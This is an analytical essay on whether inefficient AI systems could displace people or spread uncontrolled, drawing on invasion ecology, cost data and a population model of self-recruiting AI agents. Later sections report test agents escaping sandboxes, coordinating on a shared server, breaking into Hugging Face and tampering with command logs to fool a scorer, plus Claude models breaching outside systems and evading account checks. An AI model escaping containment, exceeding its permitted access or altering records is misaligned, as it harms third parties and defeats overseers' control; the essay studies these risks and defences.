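The argument's first step was the claim that some invaders displace incumbents without being more efficient. One sound case is enough to support this claim. The Californian grasslands come close, although the invaders might not keep their territory if the native perennials had enough seed.

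Successful invaders are often more efficient than the natives they displace, particularly on nutrient-poor soils. They don't have to be, but it would be false to say that most are less efficient. In dry places, invaders and natives usually use water about equally well, and on disturbed or fertilised ground a fast-growing plant can do well without using resources efficiently. The usual pattern among invaders therefore doesn't support the expectation that a less efficient AI system will displace people.

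The measured differences in efficiency between invaders and natives are mostly in the tens of percent, and none of these studies shows an invader winning with a tenth of its neighbours' efficiency. The plant evidence makes it plausible that an AI system could displace incumbents despite a modest disadvantage in efficiency, but it offers no precedent for doing so with a very large one.

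## What an AI system costs compared with a human worker

The argument about inefficient invaders matters most if AI systems are less efficient than the people they compete with. For work done at a computer, most evidence now suggests that AI systems cost less per task than people do. The cost ratio (the AI system's cost divided by the human's) is often far below 1, although it can rise above 1 on the hardest tasks.

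### What an hour of AI work costs

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, gives software tasks to AI agents, which are models that can run programs and work through many steps on their own. It also estimates how long each task takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR measures the best performance it can get, largely regardless of expense, so a longer horizon could partly reflect higher spending.

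In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord calculated what AI models cost per hour of work, counting the hours a person would have needed. He divided the budget a model needs per task to reach a given horizon by the length of that horizon. A model that needs $20 per task to reach a two-hour horizon would cost $10 an hour.

Ord read the budgets off a METR chart. Human engineers cost about $120 an hour at best, regardless of how long the task was. The models were cheapest per hour at what Ord calls the "sweet spot", after which each extra dollar buys less and less. Their hourly cost rose steeply beyond that point.

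| Worker | Point on the curve | Cost per human hour |
|---|---|---|
| Human engineer | Any task length | $120 |
| Grok 4 | Sweet spot | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Start of its final plateau | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 45-minute tasks | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 2-hour tasks | $120 |
| o3 | Sweet spot | $40 |
| o3 | Full horizon of 1.5 hours | $350 |

On the longest tasks it could complete half the time, o3 (a 2025 model from OpenAI) cost nearly three times as much as a human worker. Models that could handle longer tasks also tended to cost more per hour. Ord compared the best results to Formula 1 racing, which shows what is possible but not practical. If the pattern continued, employers would have to wait for prices to fall before they could afford what the newest models can do.

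Ord warned against relying on the finding that some models cost as much as people. METR seemed to have estimated the prices of OpenAI's reasoning models from the price of an older model, o1, and he thought the true costs might be several times lower. The chart also covered only a few models, and some of them gave their answers only at the last moment, which made it hard to see where their progress stopped.

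### Why a budget is not a price

A later reanalysis of METR's data reached nearly the opposite conclusion. For tasks close in length to each model's horizon, it compared the cost of each successful run with the cost of a person doing the same task. Runs by recent frontier models typically cost roughly 3% as much as a person, and this ratio had not risen as models improved.

The two methods disagree because one measures what successful runs spend, while the other sets a cap on spending. For example, when GPT-5 succeeded at tasks of one to two hours, the median cost was $1.29. Under Ord's method, GPT-5 reaches a time horizon in that range only with a budget of more than $10 per task, but a successful run may spend much less than its budget.

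The cap has to be so high because METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to successes and failures on tasks of all lengths, so success on a very long task also raises the estimate. Once the cap passed $10, GPT-5's horizon grew mainly because the model could finish some tasks of 4 to 16 hours. Ord's method in effect divides the price of a four-hour task by a horizon of 1.6 hours. Across the models in the reanalysis, this exaggerated the median hourly cost of a success by a factor of 9 to 64.

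The reanalysis also tested whether progress depends on high spending, by counting a success only if it cost less than a set fraction of the human cost. The horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether the cap was a quarter, an eighth or a thirty-second of the human cost, or there was no cap. Some models dropped out under the tightest caps, which left fewer points for estimating the trend.

An employer would probably pay more than 3% of what a human worker costs. The calculation leaves out failed runs, and models may succeed mostly on tasks that are cheap for them. Including failures raised the ratio for OpenAI's early reasoning models, which were expensive to run even when they failed, but made little difference for most other models. Models may also do unusually well on benchmark tasks because they have trained on similar ones. Some runs, though, cost more than necessary, because METR's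 tests give no credit for keeping costs down. The prices are also approximations, based on the amount of text each model processed.

These problems affect the level of the ratio more than its trend. The criticism of Ord's method seems right, and his high hourly figures are poor evidence that AI is less efficient than humans on tasks it can already do.

### At the edge of a model's ability

People can still be cheaper than AI on problems where the easy improvements have already been made. METR (2026) tested this by asking how much money an AI agent could spend before a person with the same budget would achieve more. It calls this amount the agent's expenditure horizon.

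The test used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on fixed hardware. Contestants had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to 86 seconds. METR interviewed two leading contributors and had an AI model estimate the work behind each record. From this, METR estimated that a further 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours, which it priced at roughly $2,500.

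Six AI models then worked on the problem, with up to $10,000 each to spend over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no gains that held up when retested. The two best, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, gained about 1.5% and 1%. Their expenditure horizons, the amounts beyond which they went from better to worse value than people, were $3,300 and $2,300. METR estimates that people would need about $3,750 to gain 1.5%, so an agent that spent its full $10,000 on the same gain would have a cost ratio of about 2.7.

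The horizons depend heavily on the estimated cost of human labour. If a 1% improvement takes $1,000 of human labour, Opus 4.8's horizon shrinks to $120, and if it takes $10,000, the horizon grows to $14,400. The agents' costs also include their experiments, which made up around 70–90% of the cost of most runs, while the human figure covers only labour. METR thinks cheaper experiments would not have changed the horizons dramatically, because the agents' progress had slowed so much. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only about half of GPT-5.5's speedup and 60% of Opus 4.8's, since some of the changes were too closely fitted to the contest's target.

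Models have kept improving since then. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

The price of matching older models' performance is falling fast. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in maths, science and games of skill. Since 2023 this cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or thirteenfold a year. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, quotes an example. In January 2025, o3 scored 75% on a difficult science exam at a cost of about 30 cents a question. By mid-2026 a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, got about the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

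At that rate, even Ord's figure of $350 an hour for o3 would fall to $27 after a year and about $2 after two. The price of software work may not fall as fast as the price of exam answers, but a high cost ratio at a model's release is weak evidence of the ratio a year or two later. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* makes this objection to Ord, whose analysis covered only models that were state of the art when they came out. Prices fall partly because developers can train small models on the written reasoning of large ones.

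Gundlach and colleagues, cited in METR's (2026) survey of ways to measure ability, found that frontier performance continues to require higher spending even as any fixed level of ability gets cheaper. An AI system is therefore most likely to be less efficient than a human worker when it is new and working on something it can barely do.

### Failed attempts, checking and physical work

An employer wants finished work, so failed attempts count towards the cost. The simplest way to include them, which METR's survey also describes, is to divide the cost of one attempt by the chance that it succeeds. If an attempt costs 3% of the human price and succeeds half the time, each success costs 6% of the human price on average.

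This assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, and that somebody can tell success from failure at no cost. Automatic tests can do that for some software. For a legal opinion or a building design, a person usually has to check, and may have to redo the work. If a person checks each attempt once and redoes the failures, the cost ratio becomes

(AI cost + checking cost) / human cost + share of attempts that fail

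The table shows how this works out for an AI system that costs 3% of the human price.

| Checking, as a share of human cost | Attempts that fail | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.23 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.63 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.03 |

In the last row, using the AI costs more than hiring the person, although the AI's own work costs almost nothing. Making the AI free would lower the ratio only to 1.00. Once AI is this cheap, further price cuts matter much less than making it more reliable or its work easier to check.

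Success rates vary widely by type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that AI agents at OpenAI complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models). With the same assumed costs of 3% for the AI and 10% for checking, the cost ratios would be 0.67 and 0.88. Most of the cost in both cases comes from people redoing failed tasks.

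Even 0.88 may be too high a price if some errors get past the checker. METR notes in its survey that raising reliability from 95% to 100% can be worth far more than raising it from 40% to 45%. An employer who could lose a customer over one bad answer might reasonably prefer a human worker despite the higher cost.

For physical work, the cost of the machine also matters. Suppose a robot costs $30 an hour to own and repair, and the AI model that controls it costs $3. A thirteenfold fall in the price of AI would cut the total from $33 to about $30.20. A person who does the same job for $25 an hour would be cheaper even if the AI were free. The low ratios in METR's data therefore don't automatically apply to plumbing or nursing.

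### Energy depends on what one counts

People who call AI inefficient often mean that it uses too much energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts by the usual estimate, twice the figure Cannell used to argue that brains are close to the practical limit. A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips, the kind METR rented for the NanoGPT runs, can draw about 10,000 watts, or 500 times as much.

But one server can work for many users at once, and it may finish a task sooner than a person. Suppose a server at full power runs 100 agents, and each takes 15 minutes to do a task that takes a person two hours. These numbers are illustrative, since the real ones vary widely with the model and the task.

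| What one counts | Person | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Power of a brain and of a whole server | 20 watts | 10,000 watts |
| Power of a brain and of one agent's share of the server | 20 watts | 100 watts |
| Energy per task, brain only | 40 watt-hours | 25 watt-hours |
| Energy per task, whole body at about 100 watts | 200 watt-hours | 25 watt-hours |

The person looks 500 times more efficient in the first row, and the AI looks eight times more efficient in the last. The comparison of energy per task also depends on how often the agent fails. If only half its attempts succeed, it uses 50 watt-hours per success, which is more than the brain uses. Counting the energy used to train the model would increase the AI's total, but a fair comparison would then have to count the energy used in the person's upbringing and schooling.

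As Cannell's figures for GPT-4 suggested, an AI system can use far more energy than a brain and still be cheap. A successful task of one to two hours typically cost $1.29 with GPT-5. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, that would buy about 13 kilowatt-hours of electricity, over 400 times what a brain uses in an hour and a half. GPT-5 presumably used far less than that, because the price also has to cover the chips. If electricity became very scarce, energy use could decide which AI systems run, but employers would still have to pay human workers' wages.

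### Why someone might accept a higher cost

An employer may choose an AI system even when its cost ratio is above 1, for example because it works faster. Suppose an online shop loses $1,000 an hour to a software fault. An engineer who charges $120 an hour and takes four hours costs the shop $480 in fees and $4,000 in lost sales, or $4,480 in total. An AI agent that fixes the fault in half an hour for $960 has a cost ratio of 2, but the shop's total cost is $1,460.

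A firm may also adopt an AI system that costs more than a human worker because it expects the price to fall. If the price fell thirteenfold a year, a system that cost three times as much as a worker would become cheaper than the worker in a little over five months. The firm might prefer to lose money for that long rather than reorganise later than its competitors.

OpenAI's researchers use so much AI that cost per hour doesn't seem to be the main concern. Udinmwen reports that top researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents. At the $150 an hour that METR assumed for NanoGPT contributors, an eight-hour day of human work costs $1,200. The comparison doesn't give a cost ratio, because it leaves out how many days of human work the agents replaced, and top researchers earn far more than $150 an hour. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* also values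 this kind of use at the prices OpenAI charges customers, which may be well above what it spends to run the models.

People who run an AI system on stolen computing power don't pay its full cost. Suppose a task takes $300 of computing, and a person would do it for $100. The ratio of AI cost to human cost is 3 when everyone's costs are counted, but 0.1 for a criminal who can hijack the computing with $10 of effort. If the criminal hijacks a cloud account, the account holder gets the bill, unless the cloud company agrees to absorb it. If the criminal hijacks someone's own machines, the owner pays for the electricity and suffers wear on the machines and slower service.

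Stolen computing power still has other uses. If the criminal could sell the access for $50, using it for the task means giving up that $50, which raises the real cost to $60. A criminal would run a wasteful AI system only if it earned more than selling the access or mining cryptocurrency. A self-spreading AI system would face a similar choice if it had to pay for anything it couldn't steal.

Theft by an inefficient system is also easier to notice. An account holder might overlook an extra $3 on a bill but is likely to question an extra $300. A system that needs a hundred times as much computing for the same work has to steal more from each victim or find more victims, and either gives people more chances to catch it. Low efficiency would then raise the break-even level, R* = (m + h) / e, in two ways, by making e smaller and h larger.

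## Starting numbers and cooperation

An invader with a lower break-even level than every resident can still die out soon after it arrives if it starts with only a few individuals. In the worked example, each invader at first reproduced at a rate of 0.3 and died at a rate of 0.2, so the population grew on average. But a lone founder may die before it reproduces, or all its offspring may. If births and deaths happen at random, a population that starts with n individuals has a (0.2 / 0.3)ⁿ chance of dying out. This is 67% for one founder, 13% for five and under 2% for ten.

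That calculation assumes that individuals die independently of one another, but a hard winter can kill all ten founders at once. The US National Academies also list shortages of food, hosts and mates among the reasons most immigrant populations fail.

### How many arrive, and how often

Propagule pressure is how many individuals of a species people introduce, and how often. *Dissecting the null model for biological invasions* (Cassey, Delean and colleagues, 2018) combined 56 studies of its effect on establishment. On average, introductions with more founders were more likely to succeed, with a correlation of about 0.44. The effect was smaller in plants than in animals, perhaps because many plants can reproduce without a mate.

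Eleven of the studies were experiments in which researchers started populations of different sizes and recorded which survived. A tenfold increase in founders multiplied the odds of establishment by about 11. If ten founders had a 25% chance, for example, a hundred would have a 79% chance. The number of founders mattered most between 10 and 100, and extra founders beyond that added little. Cassey and colleagues therefore advise cutting releases to fewer than ten individuals or, better, to none.

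Part of the overall correlation may have other causes. Studies that also controlled for factors such as how many young a species produces found a weaker effect of founder numbers. But the experiments varied founder numbers directly, so they are good evidence that the numbers themselves matter.

Spreading the same number of individuals over several arrivals can help too. *Parsing propagule pressure* describes an experiment in which the number of introductions, not their size, drove success. A later group can reinforce a dwindling population or replace one that has died out.

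### Testing the tens rule

In the 1990s the ecologist Mark Williamson popularised the "tens rule". Under this rule, about 10% of introduced species become established and about 10% of those become pests, or about 1% of all introduced species.

Measured rates are mostly higher than the tens rule predicts. Jeschke and Strayer (2005), in *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America*, examined all the freshwater fish, mammals and birds native to either continent. People had carried only about 5% of these species across the Atlantic, but about half of those established, and about half of the established species spread. Jeschke and Pyšek (2018), in *Tens rule*, pooled 102 tests of the rule and found no support for it. They suggest replacing it with a 50% rule for vertebrates and a 25% rule for other organisms. At those rates, about 25% of introduced vertebrates and 6% of other introduced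 species would both establish and spread, compared with 1% under the tens rule.

These figures are probably too high, because many failed introductions leave no record. Garden plants are a useful check, since their records usually include the failures. Schmidt and Drake (2011), in *Time since Introduction, Seed Mass, and Genome Size Predict Successful Invaders*, traced 7,866 ornamental species in Hawaii and found that 5.3% had established in the wild. The share was 31% among the 815 species that had arrived more than 80 years earlier and 2.4% among the more recent arrivals. Many of the newer plants may need more time, although early settlers may also have preferred hardier species.

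The share of established plants that become harmful also varies by location. NE CASC's *Revisiting the "Tens Rule"* (2024), from a US climate research centre, summarises a study of more than 12,000 species by Will Pfadenhauer and Bethany Bradley. About 20% became invasive worldwide, but the share was as high as 33% on tropical islands and as low as 7.2% on some mainlands.

Most introductions of plants and insects fail, but perhaps only half of vertebrate introductions do. Failure rates vary so much among living things that it would be unwise to use any of them as a base rate for AI.

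### Invaders that people paid for

Species that people release on purpose often establish at higher rates than the tens rule predicts. The National Academies put establishment at about 10% for introduced insects in general and 33% for insects chosen for biological control. For organisms released against weeds, *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?* gives a rate of 61% and attributes it partly to the large numbers released.

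Gardening has had a similar effect by accident. According to *Historical frequency of plants in nursery catalogues predicts likelihood of naturalization*, about 60% of the world's worst plant invaders came from ornamental planting. Plants that appeared more often in nursery catalogues were more likely to establish in the wild. Nurseries choose plants that suit the local conditions and sell them repeatedly, and customers look after them. *Alien plants of Europe* also lists escapes from gardens and commercial growing as the main way alien plants first reach the continent.

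Commercial AI arrives in much the same way. Customers pay for it, and suppliers adapt it to their needs. A GeekWire opinion piece cites a McKinsey survey in which 88% of organisations used AI in at least one part of their business, up from 55% two years earlier. This figure measures deliberate use, like a count of the gardens where a plant is grown. Propagule pressure would correspond more closely to the number of AI agents that end up running without supervision, and how often this happens. Wide use creates more opportunities for it, but good supervision could still keep the number small.

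A steady supply of escapes can also sustain a population that would otherwise die out. *The spread of non‐native species* (Haubrock, Tarkan and colleagues, 2025) describes "sink" populations, which persist mainly because new individuals keep arriving. If unsupervised AI agents formed a sink population, people could end it by stopping the escapes, without having to find every agent.

Large numbers protect copies of one model less than they protect a shipment of seeds, because the copies can all fail at once.

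### When individuals need company

In some species, individuals do better when there are more of them, which ecologists call an Allee effect. It is named after Warder Allee, who showed in the 1930s that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. *Pushed beyond the brink* distinguishes a weak form, in which individuals still replace themselves at very low densities, from a strong form, in which they don't. With a strong Allee effect, a population below a critical density shrinks on average, so it needs unusual luck to survive.

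The European gypsy moth, introduced to the Boston area in 1869, has this problem. Females cannot fly, and adults live only a few days. A male has to find a female by her scent, and his chances fall quickly with distance.

Vercken, Kramer and colleagues (2011), in *Critical patch size generated by Allee effect in gypsy moth, Lymantria dispar*, studied catches from scented traps along the edge of the moth's American range. They treated each cluster of traps that caught moths as one population, or patch, and checked whether any moths turned up there the following year. Larger patches were more likely to last in all 12 year-to-year comparisons, and denser ones in 10. In most of the places where traps caught moths, the area a patch needed for an even chance of lasting was between 1 and 100 square kilometres. Small patches have more edge for their area, so they lose a larger share of their moths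 to surroundings where mates are scarce.

Small groups sometimes succeed. Five muskrats escaped from a farm near Prague in 1905, and their descendants spread across Europe within three decades. *Invasion dynamics of super invaders* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce a mathematical model in which a species can avoid the Allee effect by keeping its population dense enough at the edge of its range and retreating where it becomes too sparse. In the model, such a species can spread from a patch of any size. Muskrats may not have spread this way.

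AI agents on different continents can share their work almost instantly, so the moths' critical area has no obvious counterpart for them, though a critical number might have one.

### Crawley and Tanaka's model

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, work out when a population of AI agents that recruits or starts further agents without authorisation would grow. They count only active systems that can help add more agents, so a copied file doesn't count unless it is running. A controller and its helpers count as one agent if they act as one.

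| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | Number of agents |
| τ | Average length of an attempt to add agents |
| q | Chance that one agent succeeds when working alone |
| p(N) | Chance that N agents succeed when working together |
| κ | Agents that a success adds, per agent taking part |
| μ | Share of existing agents lost during one attempt |
| β | Collaboration gain, or how quickly failure becomes rarer as numbers rise |

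If the agents work alone, the population changes at the rate

τ dN/dt = N(κq − μ)

This has the same form as the equation for grasses, with κq in place of eR and μ covering both kinds of loss. The population grows only if q is greater than μ/κ, the loss rate divided by the number of agents each success adds. If each success adds one agent and a fifth of the agents disappear during each attempt, the success rate must be above 0.20 for the population to grow. At a success rate of 0.10, a population of 100 gains 10 agents and loses 20, and a population of 10,000 gains 1,000 and loses 2,000, so both shrink by 10% with each attempt.

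If the agents work together, p(N) replaces q, and the population grows when p(N) is greater than μ/κ. To estimate p(N), Crawley and Tanaka treat the attempt as a search through a branching set of options. Looking one step further ahead multiplies the work by a branching factor B. They also assume that each small increase in depth resolves the same fraction of the cases that would otherwise fail, at a rate ρ. If N agents can do N times as much work, their chance of success is

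p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (N / N₀)^(−β), where β = ρ / ln B

Here N₀ is a population size that somebody has tested, and p₀ is its success rate. Setting p(N) equal to μ/κ gives the critical population size:

critical size = N₀ × [(1 − p₀) / (1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

In the paper's example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, the break-even rate is 20% and β is 0.035. Each doubling of the population multiplies the chance of failure by about 0.976, so lowering it from 0.90 to the break-even level of 0.80 takes nearly five doublings. The critical size is therefore 16 × (0.90 / 0.80)^(1/0.035), or about 463 agents. The next table uses the same figures and again assumes that a success adds one agent per member and that a fifth of the agents disappear during each attempt.

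| Agents | Chance of success | Average change per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.10 | −10% |
| 100 | 0.16 | −4% |
| 463 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.22 | +2% |
| 10,000 | 0.28 | +8% |

This is a strong Allee effect. Each agent is no more capable in a population of 1,000 than in one of 16, but the larger population grows and the smaller one shrinks.

### What moves the threshold

Because 1/β is nearly 29 in the example, modest changes in the other numbers move the critical size a long way.

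| Change to the example | Critical size |
|---|---|
| None | 463 |
| Losses fall by a quarter | 82 |
| 16 agents succeed 15% of the time | 90 |
| Losses rise by half | About 21,000 |
| Each agent needs twice as much computing power | About 1.7 million |

The last row shows how cooperation can help an inefficient AI system. If each agent needs twice as much computing power, the same success supports half as many new agents, which halves κ and doubles the break-even rate to 0.40. With such a small collaboration gain, a larger starting population can hardly make up for the inefficiency. But if agents gained more from working together, with β at 0.157, doubling the computing needs would raise the critical size only from 34 to 212. A population of inefficient agents could then grow from a fairly modest start.

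### What the model leaves out

Crawley and Tanaka call their model a toy theory and set out its assumptions so that others can change them. One assumption is that resources never run short. In reality, each success would add fewer agents per member as the easy resources ran out, and growth would stop once κp(N) fell to μ. If shortages began early enough, the population might never grow.

The model also assumes that each agent's risk of loss doesn't depend on the number of agents. If larger populations are easier to detect, μ rises with N, which raises the critical size or caps growth. But defenders may have limited capacity. If they can remove at most 100 agents during each attempt, while each agent working alone adds 0.1 agents on average, any population above 1,000 would outgrow the removals without cooperation. Animals can benefit in the same way when there are too many for the local predators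 to eat, which Vercken and colleagues mention as one cause of Allee effects.

The assumption that agents can easily pool their work is also optimistic, since they may repeat one another's efforts or wait for a shared coordinator. Crawley and Tanaka try several alternatives while keeping the other numbers in their example fixed.

| How useful work changes with the number of agents | Populations that grow |
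|---|---|
| In proportion to N | Above 463 |
| In proportion to N^0.72 | Above 1,714 |
| Levels off, on a scale of 1,500 agents | Above about 550 |
| Peaks at 1,500 agents, then falls | Between about 761 and 2,610 |

If work levels off in this way and β is below about 0.026, no population grows. The upper limit in the last row applies only if agents can't avoid crowding by sitting idle or splitting into separate groups.

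The result also depends on each success adding agents in proportion to the number already there. If each success instead added 100 agents regardless of how many took part, the population of 16 in the example would grow but level off at a little over 70. There would be no threshold to cross and no runaway growth. Proportional growth is a reasonable assumption if one success lets every agent add others at the same time, but much less reasonable if a success yields a fixed amount of computing power.

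The equation also tracks an average, which is misleading when the whole population depends on a single joint attempt. With the same additions and losses as before, a success multiplies the population by 1.8 and a failure multiplies it by 0.8. At the break-even rate of one success in five, five typical attempts multiply the population by 1.8 × 0.8⁴, or about 0.74, leaving it about a quarter smaller. To hold steady in the long run, the population would need a success rate of about 0.275, which takes about 7,800 agents instead of 463. If additions and losses per attempt were a tenth as large, about 615 agents would be enough. *Pushed beyond the brink* makes the general point that random fluctuations can turn a weak Allee effect into a strong one.

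### How little anyone has measured

The model does not show that current AI systems are near a threshold, and Crawley and Tanaka don't claim that it does. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a famous problem in the mathematics of fluids, but its published results for multiple agents on security-related tasks cover groups of at most 16.

Those results cover 1, 4 and 16 agents at five levels of reasoning effort. Crawley and Tanaka fitted β separately at each level and got values from 0.025 to 0.069 on a software security test, and from 0.113 to 0.328 on a test of difficult web searches. In their example, the range for the security test alone would put the critical size anywhere from 88 to about 1,800. Each fit uses only three data points, and neither test measures whether agents can increase their own numbers. For a different kind of software task, other researchers found that success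 rose with the logarithm of the number of agents, up to 1,024.

*The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators of AI risk from ecologists' models of populations and ecosystems. It also discusses the limits of this approach and how to improve AI governance.

Crawley and Tanaka propose that developers increase the number of agents gradually in controlled environments, measure how success changes with numbers, and re-estimate the critical size for each new generation of models. They call this gradual increase "population pacing". It seems a sensible precaution, since a test of 16 agents is weak evidence of how 10,000 would perform. But p(N) is much easier to measure in a sealed test than μ, which depends on how quickly people outside would find the agents and shut them down.

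## Which defences against self-spreading AI exist

How fast an AI population loses members depends on who is looking for it and what they can switch off. Many defences against hackers, fraudsters and spammers also stop software agents. The argument's third step, that some AI systems would meet few countermeasures, is therefore wrong about AI systems in general, but it is more plausible for a system that has left its developer's servers.

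In 2024, METR researchers found no decisive barrier to self-spreading AI reaching a large scale, although they disagreed about how likely that was. *RepliBench*, by Black, Stickland and colleagues, later measured how close models were to replicating themselves. It divided self-replication into four abilities: obtaining resources, copying the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of its developer's systems, starting copies on other computers, and keeping them running for a long time. The five leading models tested posed no credible threat of self-replication, but they succeeded at many of its components and were improving rapidly.

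In May 2025, a forum post imagined a variation on the forecast *AI 2027* in which rogue AI systems start replicating themselves in mid-2026. In the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic reported that summer, agents broke into other organisations' computers, but the models directing them stayed on their developers' servers.

### What the defences were built for

Most of the available countermeasures are older than AI agents, and people built them with someone else in mind.

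| Countermeasure | Built to stop | Effect on a software agent |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring by the model's developer | Customers who misuse the model | Can stop every instance at once, but only on servers the developer controls |
| Account and payment checks | Fraudsters and spammers | Block some sign-ups, and the agent can try elsewhere |
| Revoking passwords and access keys | Hackers and former staff | Locks out any intruder until it finds another way in |
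| Company security teams | Hackers | Can remove an agent from the company's machines if they notice it |
| Police | Human criminals | Can seize machines, but may find nobody to arrest |
| Chip export controls | Rival states and smugglers | Little effect on an agent that rents or steals time on installed chips |
| Cutting the power | Fires and electrical accidents | Stops anything in a known building, along with everything else there |

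Developer monitoring is potentially the strongest of these defences. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes malicious operations, from cyberattacks to scams, that the company disrupted over eight months. People carried out these operations using Claude, Anthropic's model. The same monitoring could catch a rogue agent that bought or stole access to Claude, because the company can examine what the model reads and writes.

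A developer's monitoring can't catch a copy running on somebody else's hardware. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the weights, so no company can switch off all the copies. A self-spreading system built on such a model would be free from the start of the greatest threat to it, being shut down by its developer.

Cybersecurity agencies have begun to publish advice on AI agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, covers the risks of bringing agents into an organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports similar advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) to give each agent its own identity, short-lived credentials and a named person responsible for it. These measures apply to agents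 an organisation has chosen to run. They should reduce propagule pressure but would do less to find an agent that had already escaped.

Chip controls could become more useful. Some proposals borrow from the control of nuclear material and would track where high-end chips are. A model that needs a server with eight such chips can't run on an office laptop, so searchers could use a register of these servers to decide where to look. The register would not help much against smaller models.

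### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether models can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had turned off its usual safeguards to see what the models could do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed during the incident were among those 198.

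OpenAI's technical report describes several failed defences. The company meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but the agents shared a server that supplied software. Agents exploited flaws in this server to get online and also used it as a message board. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop.

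The server failed on 4 July under the volume of agent activity. The next day, security staff took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials, which kept the agents off the internet for about three days. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents were back on the internet through a different flaw.

By 11 July, agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. They went from a single foothold to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that it detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI tools. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* adds that Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing where it came from. OpenAI made the connection only on 20 July, a day after an alarm about its own systems.

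METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with a Redwood Research researcher, found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Their numbers rose because OpenAI launched more batches of agents on 10 and 11 July. Nothing in OpenAI's incident summary suggests that the agents copied their model to outside computers. In Crawley and Tanaka's terms, κ was zero, since a successful attack added no agents. The agents formed a sink population that OpenAI replenished with new batches.

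Techniques and goals did spread, though. Over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began soon joined in. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running, for reasons METR could not establish, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. Hugging Face may therefore not have ended the attack on its own.

On 19 July, agents built on a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left in storage and used it to regain administrator access to the shared server. OpenAI then stopped the test, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and began rebuilding the affected systems. By 23 July it had shut down the models behind most of the attack and locked away their weights, but on 29 July staff found another version from the same family and shut that down too. Outsiders looking for a stolen copy would probably do worse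 than OpenAI, which overlooked a version of its own model for six days during an emergency.

### Would monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI has monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI had already used the incident to improve its detection of such behaviour when it made this estimate, so the monitors might do less well against unfamiliar behaviour.

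Monitors also need records that agents can't alter. METR found that agents had tampered with the record of their own commands in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. The tampering was small in scale, and where the agents gave a reason, they were trying to fool the test's automatic scorer, not people. More extensive tampering could hide an attack from any monitor that relied on those records.

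OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This would have been fast enough to interrupt the 13-hour advance through Hugging Face if an alarm had gone off at the start. In June, an alarm went off, but the people who investigated it let the test continue. The new rule addresses that mistake more directly than a better detector would.

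### Claude models in real systems

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three cases in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems during tests. Its fuller assessment in September added a fourth case, from January, that nobody had noticed until August. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

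The failure was simpler than the one at OpenAI. An outside partner had built all four tests. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The models ran without their usual safeguards against cyberattacks. Each incident involved one instance at a time, and the agents did not coordinate or try to hide evidence.

One of the runs accidentally tested real-world account checks. Claude Mythos 5 needed an email address to upload a malicious package to the public library that most Python software comes from. One way to get an address required a phone number, and the model couldn't find a way to pay for one. It then got an address from a free service that the library hadn't blocked, and opened an account. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's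 database.

The payment and phone checks worked, but they protected only the service that used them. An agent can keep trying services until it finds one that serves the same purpose with weaker checks, so the weakest check matters much more than the strictest. The package reached 15 systems, but the model remained a single instance throughout.

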